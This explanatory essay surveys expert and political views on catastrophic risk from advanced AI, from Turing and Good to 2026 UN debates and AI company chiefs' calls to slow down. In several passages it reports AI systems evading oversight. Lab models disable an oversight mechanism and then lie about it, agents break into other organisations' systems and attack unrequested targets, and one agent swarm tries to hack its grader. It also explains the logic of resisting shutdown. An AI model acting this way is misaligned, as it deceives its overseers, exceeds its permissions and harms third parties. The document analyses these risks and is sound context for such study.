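# Is advanced AI a serious threat? What leaders and researchers say, and the case for planning now

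## What "a serious threat" means, and where the question came from

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people would otherwise do by thinking, such as translating a contract, writing a program or proving a theorem. Today's leading systems learn from very large collections of text, images and other data. Nobody writes out their behaviour rule by rule or can fully predict it. "Advanced AI" loosely means systems that match or exceed people at most intellectual work.

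Heads of government, company chiefs and AI researchers disagree in public about whether advanced AI could do catastrophic harm, and about what to do before anyone knows. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, describes the same split among experts. Some think outcomes as bad as human extinction are implausible, while others think they are likely enough to deserve attention, given how bad they would be. Part of the disagreement is about facts, and part comes from people using the same words for different things.

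### The main terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do a broad range of intellectual tasks at least as well as people can. The term is loose, as ABC News noted in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). One speaker may mean a program that could do an office job and another a program that could run a research laboratory, so the two will give different dates for AGI's arrival even if they agree about how AI will develop. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Many of the worst scenarios require superintelligence, though some of the others don't require even AGI.

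Bengio and colleagues define risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. A catastrophic risk is the chance of very large harm, such as mass deaths. Studies use different thresholds for "very large". Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, set theirs at harm to roughly a tenth of the world's population, or some 800 million people. An existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a similarly permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. The difference is whether humanity can recover. The Black Death killed a third of Europe, but Europe recovered, so Grey and Segerie class it as a catastrophe. A worldwide tyranny that nobody could ever remove might kill fewer people but would still count as existential.

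Loss of control, the term that causes the most confusion, means that AI systems act against human intentions in a way people cannot stop or correct. Bengio and colleagues reserve it for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a lower bar: "humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025). *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control, says that even a chatbot that bypasses one of its own guardrails is technically a case. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) found no common definition in writing on AI or in other safety-critical industries, although both the EU code and a California law already cover the risk. Depending on the definition, one person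 can say that loss of control has already happened and another that it is decades away, and both can be right. Even the severe kind need not end in extinction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) also lists dystopias and the complete marginalisation of humanity as outcomes.

Misuse is simpler. It means people deliberately using AI to do harm.

### Four claims that sound like one

Someone who calls AI a serious threat may mean that the harm is possible, that it is likely enough to matter, that it may come soon, or that it should outrank other priorities. A person can accept the first claim without accepting the others.

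Two invented examples show how speakers can use the same words to make different claims. A science minister tells a committee, "AI is an existential threat, so we pay four people to study it, as we do for asteroids." A senator tells a rally, "AI is an existential threat, and we have two years to deal with it before anything else on our desks matters." The minister claims that the harm is possible and likely enough to justify four salaries, but gives no date, and the small budget implies that AI does not come first. The senator also claims that the harm is near and that it comes first. A newspaper that quoted only the first five words of each sentence would make the two appear to agree.

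The claims also need different evidence. To show that a harm is possible, you only have to describe a way it could happen that is consistent with known facts. Showing that it is likely requires an estimate of its probability and a view on how high is too high. Even a probability that many people would call small can imply many deaths. If there is a 1 percent chance that AI kills all eight billion people, the expected number of deaths is 80 million, which is within the range of 50 to 100 million that Grey and Segerie give for the 1918 influenza. This result is only as reliable as the 1 percent figure, which is a judgement because such an event has no precedent.

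The word "plausible" often blurs the difference between possible and likely. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 experimental studies of eight properties that could lead to loss of control, including strategic deception and self-preservation. They assessed whether each study measured what it set out to measure, whether it covered the whole property, and whether its result would hold outside the laboratory. Their overall verdict was "weakly plausible", which grades the quality and direction of the evidence and gives no probability. They warn against reading it as "unlikely". The evidence mostly pointed towards the risk, but it came from artificial settings and from systems available up to mid-2025. They doubt that responsible researchers could ever run a fully realistic test of the most dangerous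 properties.

Timing and priority are also separate questions. A person might expect the danger within five years and still rank it below malaria, reasoning that money spent on malaria certainly saves lives while nobody yet knows how to spend money well on AI. Another might expect it in forty years and rank it first, because the safeguards would take that long to build.

### Two routes to disaster

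In one route, nobody intends the harm. Developers train a system by rewarding behaviour that looks right, and the system may learn a goal that fits the rewards but differs from the one they intended. Bengio and colleagues give a small example in which researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach a location, but nobody watching could have known this while the coin stayed put.

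With a coin this is harmless, but suppose the system can plan over months and has access to money and computers. Uuk and colleagues describe instrumental convergence, in which an agent that is good at pursuing a goal tends to gather resources, keep itself running and resist interference, because these things help with almost any goal. A system can't reach its goals once people have shut it down, so it has a reason to avoid shutdown even without malice or consciousness. If it can also tell when its overseers are testing it, it may behave well until it has so much access that they can no longer take it back.

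According to Bengio and colleagues, this can happen only if a system has the capabilities to undermine control, has a propensity to use them that way, and is deployed somewhere that gives it the opportunity. Some sceptics say that AI will never have the capabilities, and others say that monitoring will catch the behaviour in time. The laboratory evidence is suggestive but hard to interpret. In one experiment, models instructed to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. This shows that the models could do it, but the instruction partly encouraged the behaviour, so the experiment is weaker evidence of what they would do without it.

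Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, judged that AI systems at the time could not yet cause a severe loss of control. ABC News reports that in July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI companies, each disclosed that their models had hacked into other organisations' systems, although people had disabled some of the guardrails. These incidents are strong evidence of what models can do, but weaker evidence that a model would keep resisting once people tried to correct it.

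In a slower variant, passive loss of control, people hand one decision after another to AI systems because their competitors do and because they trust the results, until the decisions become too complex for anyone to check. This happens without any system resisting human control.

In the misuse route, the AI system follows the instructions of a user who wants to do mass harm. Such harm has usually taken skill, and few skilled people are willing to do it. Grey and Segerie argue that AI removes this bottleneck, so that one motivated person might manage what used to take a team of experts. That person first has to get past the safeguards, by rewording a request that the model refused or splitting it into innocent-looking steps. They can also download a model whose weights (the learned numbers that make it work) are public and remove its safeguards.

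After that the attacker has to carry out the attack, which for a biological weapon takes materials and laboratory work. Several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make one, but Bengio and colleagues find it hard to tell how much the material barriers still prevent such attacks. A cyberattack faces far fewer of these barriers. According to ABC News, Anthropic reported in 2025 that hackers, very likely from a Chinese state-sponsored group, had used its AI against about 30 companies and government agencies.

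A person can take one route seriously and dismiss the other. The routes need different remedies, since keeping a model away from criminals would not correct a goal that its makers gave it by mistake. The two can also combine, because someone could deliberately instruct a system to escape human control.

### From Turing to the warnings of 2014

The worry is older than the electronic computer. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler published a letter, "Darwin Among the Machines", in a New Zealand newspaper, and he returned to the idea in his novel *Erewhon*. Alan Turing, the British mathematician who set out the basic principles of computation, took it up in a BBC radio talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951). Turing argued that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen their wits on one another, so at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control",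 as in Butler's book, although the machines in the book never do. In another 1951 warning, quoted in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019), Turing said that even if people could keep the machines subservient, perhaps by "turning off the power at strategic moments", we would still feel greatly humbled. He did not explain why the machines would want control.

Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), described how machines could cause harm while pursuing goals that people had given them. Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) began as a lecture in December 1959. His evidence was a checkers program that, after 10 to 20 hours of practice, could beat the person who had programmed it. He argued that such machines work faster than people can follow, so their operators may not realize in time that they should switch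 them off. A bottle factory set to maximum output could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier. A machine that learned from war games when to launch missiles might win on points even if the country did not survive. Wiener concluded that before people start a machine they cannot interrupt, they need to check that the goal they have given it is what they actually want, and not "merely a colorful imitation of it". ABC News describes Wiener as warning of machines that pursue their own objectives, but his text is about objectives that people state badly and machines carry out too fast for anyone to stop.

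I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes at Bletchley Park, added the idea of runaway improvement. In a lecture for IBM, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), he said that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that the resulting "explosion" might end in Utopia or in the extermination of the human race. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) made the argument precise. It defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, which is very nearly what "superintelligence" means now. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines, those could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The argument doesn't account for the possibility that each improvement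 is harder to find than the last, in which case the explosion might die out.

Good called this machine the last invention people would ever need to make. As Barrat observes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, writers who quote the line tend to drop its ending, the condition that the machine be "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". They also drop the opening sentence of Good's paper, where he wrote that human survival depends on building the machine early. Good saw the danger in 1965 but still wanted the machine built soon. In 1998 he wrote that he suspected "survival" should read "extinction", because international competition would keep anyone from holding the machines back.

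The question reached a mass audience in 2014. In August the entrepreneur Elon Musk recommended Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and wrote that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. At MIT in October, as Live Science reported in *Elon Musk* (2014), he guessed that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat" and said he was increasingly inclined to favour regulatory oversight, perhaps at the national and international level. In December the physicist Stephen Hawking said in the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race".

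Measured against the four claims, Hawking and Musk both said less than the headlines suggest. Hawking said "could", so he claimed only a possibility. Musk ranked AI against other existential threats, which is a kind of claim about priority, but he offered the ranking as a guess and put no number on it. The BBC also spoke to Rollo Carpenter, creator of the conversation program Cleverbot, who expected full AI within decades and thought people would stay in charge "for a decently long time". But he agreed with Hawking that disaster was possible, saying nobody could know whether such a machine would help us, ignore us or conceivably destroy us.

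When Musk spoke about oversight in 2014, he was in effect addressing governments. In 2023, world leaders met for an AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and commissioned the international report that Bengio chairs. Company chiefs and researchers have since signed several joint statements about the danger.

### Who is speaking

Neither Hawking nor Musk was an AI researcher, while the man who took a calmer view in the BBC's story built AI software. One example doesn't prove that people who work on AI are generally less worried, but it is a reason to consider their views separately.

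A leader is someone with the power to decide for many others: a head of government, a minister, the head of an international body, or the founder or chief executive of a large company. An AI researcher does technical work on AI and publishes it, whether or not it concerns safety. A forecaster puts probabilities on many kinds of questions and has a track record that others can score. An AI safety specialist works mainly on how AI could do great harm and how to prevent it.

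Their answers differ partly because they know different things. Researchers understand how the systems work, but that does not make them good at predicting when future inventions will arrive or how governments will react. Forecasters have practice with probabilities, but their track records come from questions that were settled within months or a few years, unlike the question of human extinction. Leaders see intelligence briefings or unreleased models, and they also have voters or shareholders to please. Safety specialists have usually thought about the problem longest, but many entered the field because they already believed in the danger. A high average risk estimate among them is therefore weak evidence of what a newcomer would conclude from the same facts.

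Some people belong to more than one group. Yoshua Bengio is a prominent AI researcher who now works largely on safety, and Dario Amodei was a researcher before he became Anthropic's chief executive. Both men might appear in a survey of researchers and on a list of safety advocates, so agreement between the two may partly come from counting the same people twice.

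## What political leaders have said

Politicians almost never put a probability on an AI catastrophe. The exact wording determines which of the four claims a leader is making, and some famous quotations are weaker than people assume.

### From Obama to Vance

In an interview that *WIRED* magazine published in October 2016, Barack Obama, then US president, said he worried about a self-teaching program with a single job, such as finding a way to launch nuclear missiles. He told his national security team "don't worry as much yet about machines taking over the world" and asked them to worry instead about hostile states and other groups using such software to break into systems. He thought misuse was possible fairly soon and loss of control was further off. He also joked that someone should stay close to the power cord, which is roughly the safeguard Turing had mentioned in 1951.

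Hillary Clinton, who lost the 2016 presidential election, told the radio host Hugh Hewitt in November 2017 that AI "is not our friend". The remark puts her in lists of alarmed politicians, but she was summarizing warnings from Bill Gates, Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking. Her own example was the millions of drivers who might lose their jobs to self-driving vehicles, and she proposed an expert commission in response. She went further in her memoir *What Happened* (2017), writing that every campaign trip to Silicon Valley had left her more alarmed and that her staff dreaded she would bring up "the rise of the robots" at a town hall in Iowa. One memoir is weak evidence, but it suggests that politicians in those years may have said less in public than they believed. Former leaders have less to lose by speaking out, and in The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good*, former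 presidents and prime ministers, together with AI leaders and Nobel prize winners, write that the gap in governance "is becoming a crisis".

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in signing a declaration that the most capable models had "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". This covers both misuse and loss of control, but it claims only that the harm is possible. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister who hosted the summit, had said a week earlier that in the most unlikely and extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely, but that nobody needed to lose sleep over it for now. In a London speech the week of the summit, Kamala Harris, then US vice president, asked whether a faulty algorithm that throws an old person off a health plan is not existential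 for that person. She was extending the word to harms from systems already in use, which are very different from the threat Sunak described.

JD Vance, her successor, told the Paris AI summit in February 2025 that he had come to talk about opportunity, and that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He warned that heavy regulation could kill the industry as it took off, and that large companies may ask for safety rules to keep out competitors. He didn't argue that the harm was impossible. When the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked him that May whether the government could pause AI if it had to, Vance said he didn't know, because China might carry on and leave Americans at the mercy of Chinese AI.

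### The Call for Control

The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that 128 of 194 statements in the United Nations General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026 mentioned AI, compared with five delegations four years earlier. Many of the 128 were about something other than catastrophe. China Daily's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reports that South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, spoke mainly about sharing the benefits fairly. Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, attacked the power of a handful of technology companies. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskiy, warned that AI may soon begin to decide what happens on the battlefield, according to AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

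The leaders who did have loss of control in mind published a joint text on 21 September, the day before the debate opened. Jonas Gahr Støre, Norway's prime minister, and Alexander Stubb, Finland's president, drew it up. A few days earlier, Støre argued in Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026) that if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made, governments would have stepped in. This is a good argument for at least checking the AI executives' warnings, though its strength depends on how far governments should believe them.

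*A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) is about a page long. Its signatories say that capable systems have recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorized access to real-world systems, and that "leading scientists and executives" warn that development could outrun the ability to manage it. They then make three demands:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation, with enough access for qualified evaluators to assess the risks.
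2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation.
3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

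The leaders' wording is milder than some of the coverage. Roytburg (2026), in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*, describes them as urging binding safety measures. They do call for "mandatory" testing, but they address that demand to companies and don't say who would enforce it. They ask governments only to "explore" the new institution. They don't mention extinction or superintelligence, or ask anyone to pause. They do claim that the danger is real, near enough to require action "now", and already evident in incidents, but they don't rank it against war or climate change.

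The Finnish page lists 22 signatories. Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission, and the other 21 come from 20 countries, since Finland's president and prime minister both signed. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) gave the same totals at the launch. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) counted 21 countries plus the Commission. The difference could come from a late signature, since the list was still open, or from counting Finland twice. The signatories include Germany's Friedrich Merz, Canada's Mark Carney, Australia's Anthony Albanese, and the leaders of Kenya, South Africa, Singapore and Kazakhstan. Stanciuc notes that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. Most frontier models come from American and Chinese companies, so the signatories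 were largely asking for control over technology built in other countries.

### Guterres and Trump

António Guterres gave his last speech to the annual debate as UN Secretary-General on 22 September. "Humans are increasingly handing over power to machines," he said, pointing to AI agents that had gone rogue and autonomous weapons already in military use. According to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026), he wanted the leading countries to share information on emerging safety risks and called for a multilateral framework to manage them. China Daily adds that he wanted independent oversight. A few days earlier, the Center on International Cooperation reports, he had named runaway AI, the climate crisis and deepening inequalities as "three existential threats". This is the closest any statement from that week comes to the fourth claim, that AI belongs at the top of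 the agenda. But inequality, though damaging, doesn't usually threaten extinction or anything as permanent, so Guterres was using "existential" more loosely than AI researchers do.

Later the same day, Donald Trump told the Assembly that his country "totally rejects" international control of AI, which he called a "globalist scheme", and that he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the industrial revolution". Kovac (2026) reports in *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* that Trump compared the warnings about AI with those about climate change, which he has often called a hoax, and said that whoever masters the technology first wins.

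Trump denies that AI is an existential threat, but he still wants the American government to have power over AI companies. In the UN speech he said "we have to be careful" and promised that the Justice Department would watch AI closely. Roytburg says that in a Truth Social post earlier that month, Trump called the existential threat a "hoax" and wrote that the only safeguard AI needed was a "high IQ" president. In the same post he boasted of his administration's criminal and regulatory power over AI companies. His administration has used such power. Roytburg writes that it stalled the release of Anthropic's Mythos model and that the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk.

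### The Security Council

On 23 September the Security Council held what the Center on International Cooperation calls its first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of control. France, which convened the meeting, argued that the Council should be involved because AI spreads expertise in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons, which makes it a matter of international security. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked for common standards, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026).

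Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, compared the moment to the dawn of the atomic age. According to a Chinese-language report by 尚 and 谭 (2026), *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*, he said that the development of AI capabilities must keep pace with people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks, and he wanted states to write common rules within the UN. The day before, Emmanuel Macron had told the General Assembly that countries must be able to audit the models they use. China Daily reports that he also said a race to develop frontier models was under way and that France meant to take part. The two positions are compatible if the rules bind every competitor. Otherwise France, like every other country in the race, has a reason to wait for someone else to slow down first.

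Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, went further than Barrot in endorsing the warnings themselves. He said the company heads "are telling us in stark terms" that the world can't leave it to them to prevent disaster, and "we cannot ignore them because they are right". He promised that Britain would make AI central to its G20 presidency in 2027 and seek a single set of global standards. Stanciuc reports that Andy Burnham, the prime minister, also wanted to use the presidency to broker a global agreement. Neither Britain nor France had signed the Call for Control, yet both wanted at least as much international control as its signatories did, so the lack of a signature is poor evidence that a government is unworried.

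Replying for the United States, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control, even if reasonable, did not justify pausing AI's development or creating new international structures to restrain it. He said international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", and offered allies a share in the benefits of American technology. Russia's deputy ambassador also rejected outside control. According to 尚 and 谭, he said that reducing the risk means above all keeping AI under human control, and that each state should decide on those controls for itself.

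### China's position

China's own statements favour international governance, though Western reports often present it as the other great power that refused to sign. Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) summarises what the Chinese ambassador, Fu Cong, told the Council. Fu called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation to address risks from AI itself and from its use, and for a crackdown on misuse by terrorists and criminals. He wanted the UN to be the main channel for governance, with a stronger voice for developing countries. He also promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and which is based in Shanghai, as the first intergovernmental body for AI.

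His conditions were that every country should be free to choose its own AI technology and that nobody should form exclusive cliques or force others to take sides. China was objecting to American restrictions on technology, though AsiaOne notes that Fu did not name the powers seeking "digital hegemony". He also encouraged open-source models, which many Chinese companies publish. Such models make part of the misuse problem worse, since anyone who downloads one can remove its safeguards.

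When discussing military AI, Fu said that humans must always keep the final decision. He does not say anywhere in Xinhua's summary that AI could escape human control and cause a catastrophe. But China had already accepted that possibility in writing by signing the Bletchley declaration, which covers unintentional catastrophic harm. Fu repeated the main points to the Council on 24 November. In Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026), he backs the UN as the main channel for governing technology and opposes "overstretching the concept of national security".

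### October and November

In its October review of the UN week, the Center on International Cooperation lists "a narrow US–China deal on AI incidents" among the developments. The deal shows that a government can reject global governance and still make an agreement with a competitor.

France followed up on 9 November with its own text, the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). Its signatories cite the Call for Control as groundwork and declare that no state, company or international organisation can manage all the risks alone. Their first commitment is a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Unlike the September text, this one was also signed by companies. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral, which promised shutdown mechanisms, and reports that the French safety group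 CeSIA objected that the text lacks teeth. Nichols (2026) reports in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* that Canada signed too. Three days later, in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Britain and Norway agreed to work together on areas including AI security and international governance.

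The United States joined a different kind of agreement. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), citing the *Financial Times*, describes an effort by nine governments to protect AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China. The United States will work with other countries to protect its AI industry from a rival, but it rejects a global body that might constrain that industry.

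### Legislators

More than 125 British lawmakers have backed a demand by the campaign group ControlAI that the government formally recognise superintelligence as a threat to national and global security. They are a sizeable minority, as the House of Commons alone has 650 members. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads the effort, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that companies were racing towards superintelligence "despite acknowledging that it could pose an existential threat to humanity". She said nobody knows when such systems will arrive, so her case doesn't depend on their arriving soon. Like Macron, she wants her country to do better in the race as well as restrain it, and she calls for more British investment in AI because the country depends on American and Chinese models.

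In the US Congress, the division does not follow party lines. In September 2025, Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would require developers to submit the most advanced systems for government evaluation before release. Ahmed mentions a newer bipartisan proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act. The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues for stopping the development of superintelligence. Its companion page, *Will elected officials recognize this as a real threat?*, quotes politicians from both parties. One calls superintelligence "one of the largest existential threats that we face right now" and asks what would happen if China or Russia lost control of their systems. Another is less certain, saying that general AI may be a few years away, or decades, or impossible, but that the future is too important to leave to chance. The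 page's publishers chose quotations that suited their case, so the selection doesn't show how common such views are in Congress.

Opposition to state AI laws has also come from both parties. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, pushed in 2025 for a ten-year freeze on such laws, arguing that a patchwork of rules would make America lose the race with China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop the proposal. Zoe Lofgren, a senior House Democrat from California, opposed a state bill on frontier models in 2024 because she thought it concentrated on hypothetical existential risks and neglected demonstrable harms such as deepfakes and discrimination.

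Sorted by the four claims, the main statements look like this:

| Speaker or text | Possible? | Likely enough to act on? | Soon? | Priority | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2016 | Yes | Misuse, yes | Misuse, yes; takeover, not "yet" | Misuse before takeover | Better security |
| Clinton, 2017 | Yes, citing others | Yes, enough to study | Not stated | Not ranked | Expert commission |
| Bletchley declaration, 2023 | Yes, "even catastrophic" | Not stated | No date | Understanding the risks is urgent | Cooperation |
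| Vance, 2025 | Not denied | Not stated | Not stated | Opportunity first | Light regulation |
| Call for Control, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | "Act now", not ranked | Testing, common standards, perhaps a new institution |
| Guterres, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Already under way | One of three top threats | UN framework |
| Miliband, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Not stated | Heart of Britain's G20 | Global standards |
| Fu Cong, 2026 | Yes, in general terms | Yes | Not stated | Equal with development | UN rules, no blocs |
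| Trump, 2026 | Existential threat a "hoax" | No | Not stated | Growth first | National oversight only |
| Kratsios, 2026 | Not denied | Not stated | Not stated | Benefits first | No new global structure |

### Why the opponents reject international control

Trump is the only person in the table who calls the existential danger false. Vance, Kratsios and the Russian delegate reject a remedy, and someone could share their objections and still think the danger is severe.

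Their simplest reason is growth. If AI will matter more than the industrial revolution, every year of delay postpones cures and higher incomes for a great many people. That is a strong argument against a general pause, but a much weaker one against the testing before release and shared incident reports that the Call's signatories want for a small number of frontier models. Trump and Kratsios were responding as much to American executives who had asked for a slower pace as to foreign governments, and they treated the two requests as one. Miliband also disputes the trade-off. He told the Council that countries will get the full benefits only if regulation is in place.

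The argument from rivalry is harder to answer. A country that restrains itself may hand the lead to one that doesn't, and if the winner gains lasting military superiority, it would be reckless to come second. But this is only an argument against restraint by one side alone, and it gives both sides a reason to want a deal that each can verify. It also assumes that whoever builds the most powerful system first will be able to control it. One of the American politicians on the book's page doubts this, and says that the race to be first in AI may be "the race to be the first to lose control". If that is right, winning brings no safety, and it hardly matters which country's system escapes. So the rivalry argument doesn't avoid the question of whether loss of control is a serious possibility, and much of the dispute depends on the answer.

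All three powers care about sovereignty, but they mean different things by it. China wants freedom from American technology restrictions, Russia wants each state to set its own controls, and the United States doesn't want foreigners governing its companies. The American objection is strongest against the Call's third demand, for an institution that can verify what companies have built. Such an institution would need access to companies' most valuable secrets, and governments with no frontier industry of their own would help decide how it used them. The counterargument is that the harm crosses borders too. According to the Center on International Cooperation, Albanese disclosed on the day the Council met that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government database of health statistics. Australia had no say in how the American company tested that agent. If the United States alone decides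 how to control its models, other countries live with risks they never accepted, which they can also call a loss of sovereignty.

Trump's remaining reason is that the people making the predictions have been wrong before. He told the Assembly that the critics of AI were "the very same people" who had said that global warming would kill everyone in twelve years. The example is a bad one, because climate scientists reported in 2018 that emissions would have to fall steeply by 2030 to hold warming to 1.5 degrees, not that everyone would die. A better version of the argument is that nobody has a track record at forecasting the end of humanity, so a confident forecast of it deserves little trust. But this applies equally to the confident forecast that AI will outdo the industrial revolution, on which Trump rested his policy. The argument also has little bearing on the break-ins that the Call's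 signatories describe, which had already happened. A person who distrusts every prediction about superintelligence can still want to know how those break-ins happened.

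## What business leaders have said, and whether self-interest discredits it

Ed Miliband told the Security Council that the heads of the AI companies were right in their warnings about AI. He was relying on people who earn their living from the technology, but Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, does too, and he calls the same warnings nonsense.

### Altman and Musk

Sam Altman, now chief executive of OpenAI, called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity" in *Machine intelligence, part 1* (Altman, 2015), a blog post he published that February, before OpenAI existed. He thought an engineered virus was more certain to happen but would probably leave survivors. A machine might wipe people out without being hostile, while pursuing some other goal, much as we wash bacteria off our hands. Altman gave no date, but said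 it was "sloppy, dangerous thinking" to dismiss the danger because it seemed remote.

Altman's public position has changed little since. ControlAI, the group behind the British lawmakers' campaign, keeps a list of dated quotations chosen to alarm. In January 2023 he said the bad case was "lights out for all of us". In June 2025 he sounded calmer, writing that humanity was close to digital superintelligence and that things were so far "much less weird" than one might expect. That October, when an interviewer asked whether he still thought superintelligence was the greatest threat to mankind's existence, he said yes. According to the list, he also said in 2015 that AI would most likely end the world, but that there would be great companies in the meantime. That reads like a joke, and the quotation alone can't show how seriously he meant it.

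After his 2014 remarks, Elon Musk gave $10 million for research on the risks, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) describes how he and Altman launched OpenAI as its co-chairs in December 2015. Unlike most politicians, Musk gives numbers. In February 2025 he put the chance of annihilation at 20 percent. A month later Senator Ted Cruz asked him how real the prospect of killer robots was, and he said "20% likely, maybe 10%", within five to ten years. He thus makes three of the four claims (that the threat is possible, likely enough to matter, and soon), but his estimate is a guess, since he halved it in the same sentence.

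### Amodei's call for a slower pace

In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, said he saw no reason in principle why AGI couldn't destroy humanity. In October 2023 he put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization" at 10 to 25 percent, and in September 2025 he gave a 25 percent chance of things going "really, really badly". Neither phrase specifies how bad the outcome must be, so the two figures may not measure the same thing. In a January 2026 essay of nearly 20,000 words, he said the world was considerably closer to real danger than in 2023, as The Irish Times reported in *‘Humanity needs to wake up’ to AI dangers, says Anthropic chief* (2026).

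Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, he said, because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He thought the damage could grow from there, but he gave no date for anything worse than this economic catastrophe.

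Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each leading company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments where the law is an obstacle. Third, democracies try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei said that pacing did not mean halting training or technical progress.

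He also explained that he had seen little sense in a slowdown in 2023 because the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone much, so researchers would have had little to study in the extra time. Now they have plenty to study, and he thought even a year or two, well spent, could greatly reduce the risk. This is a reasonable answer to people who accuse him of changing his mind, but it means the company had to build the dangerous models before it could see the value of slowing down.

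The other chief executives responded within hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Musk wrote "Dario is right" about an hour after the essay appeared. Altman agreed at 12:30, and in an interview released the same day he said that OpenAI had too much safety work to do to go public this year. That evening Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work. Musk had also signed the March 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause, in the same month that he incorporated his own AI company, xAI, although Berkowitz writes that he had joined no earlier industry call for a slowdown.

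Eleven days later Amodei and Altman addressed the Security Council. Amodei said that AI, if managed poorly, "could be a risk to humanity as a whole", and Altman said that "we could lose control of the future to AI" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). Amodei asked states to agree not to let AI build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing. Both men also said that no single company or country should hold the power of AI.

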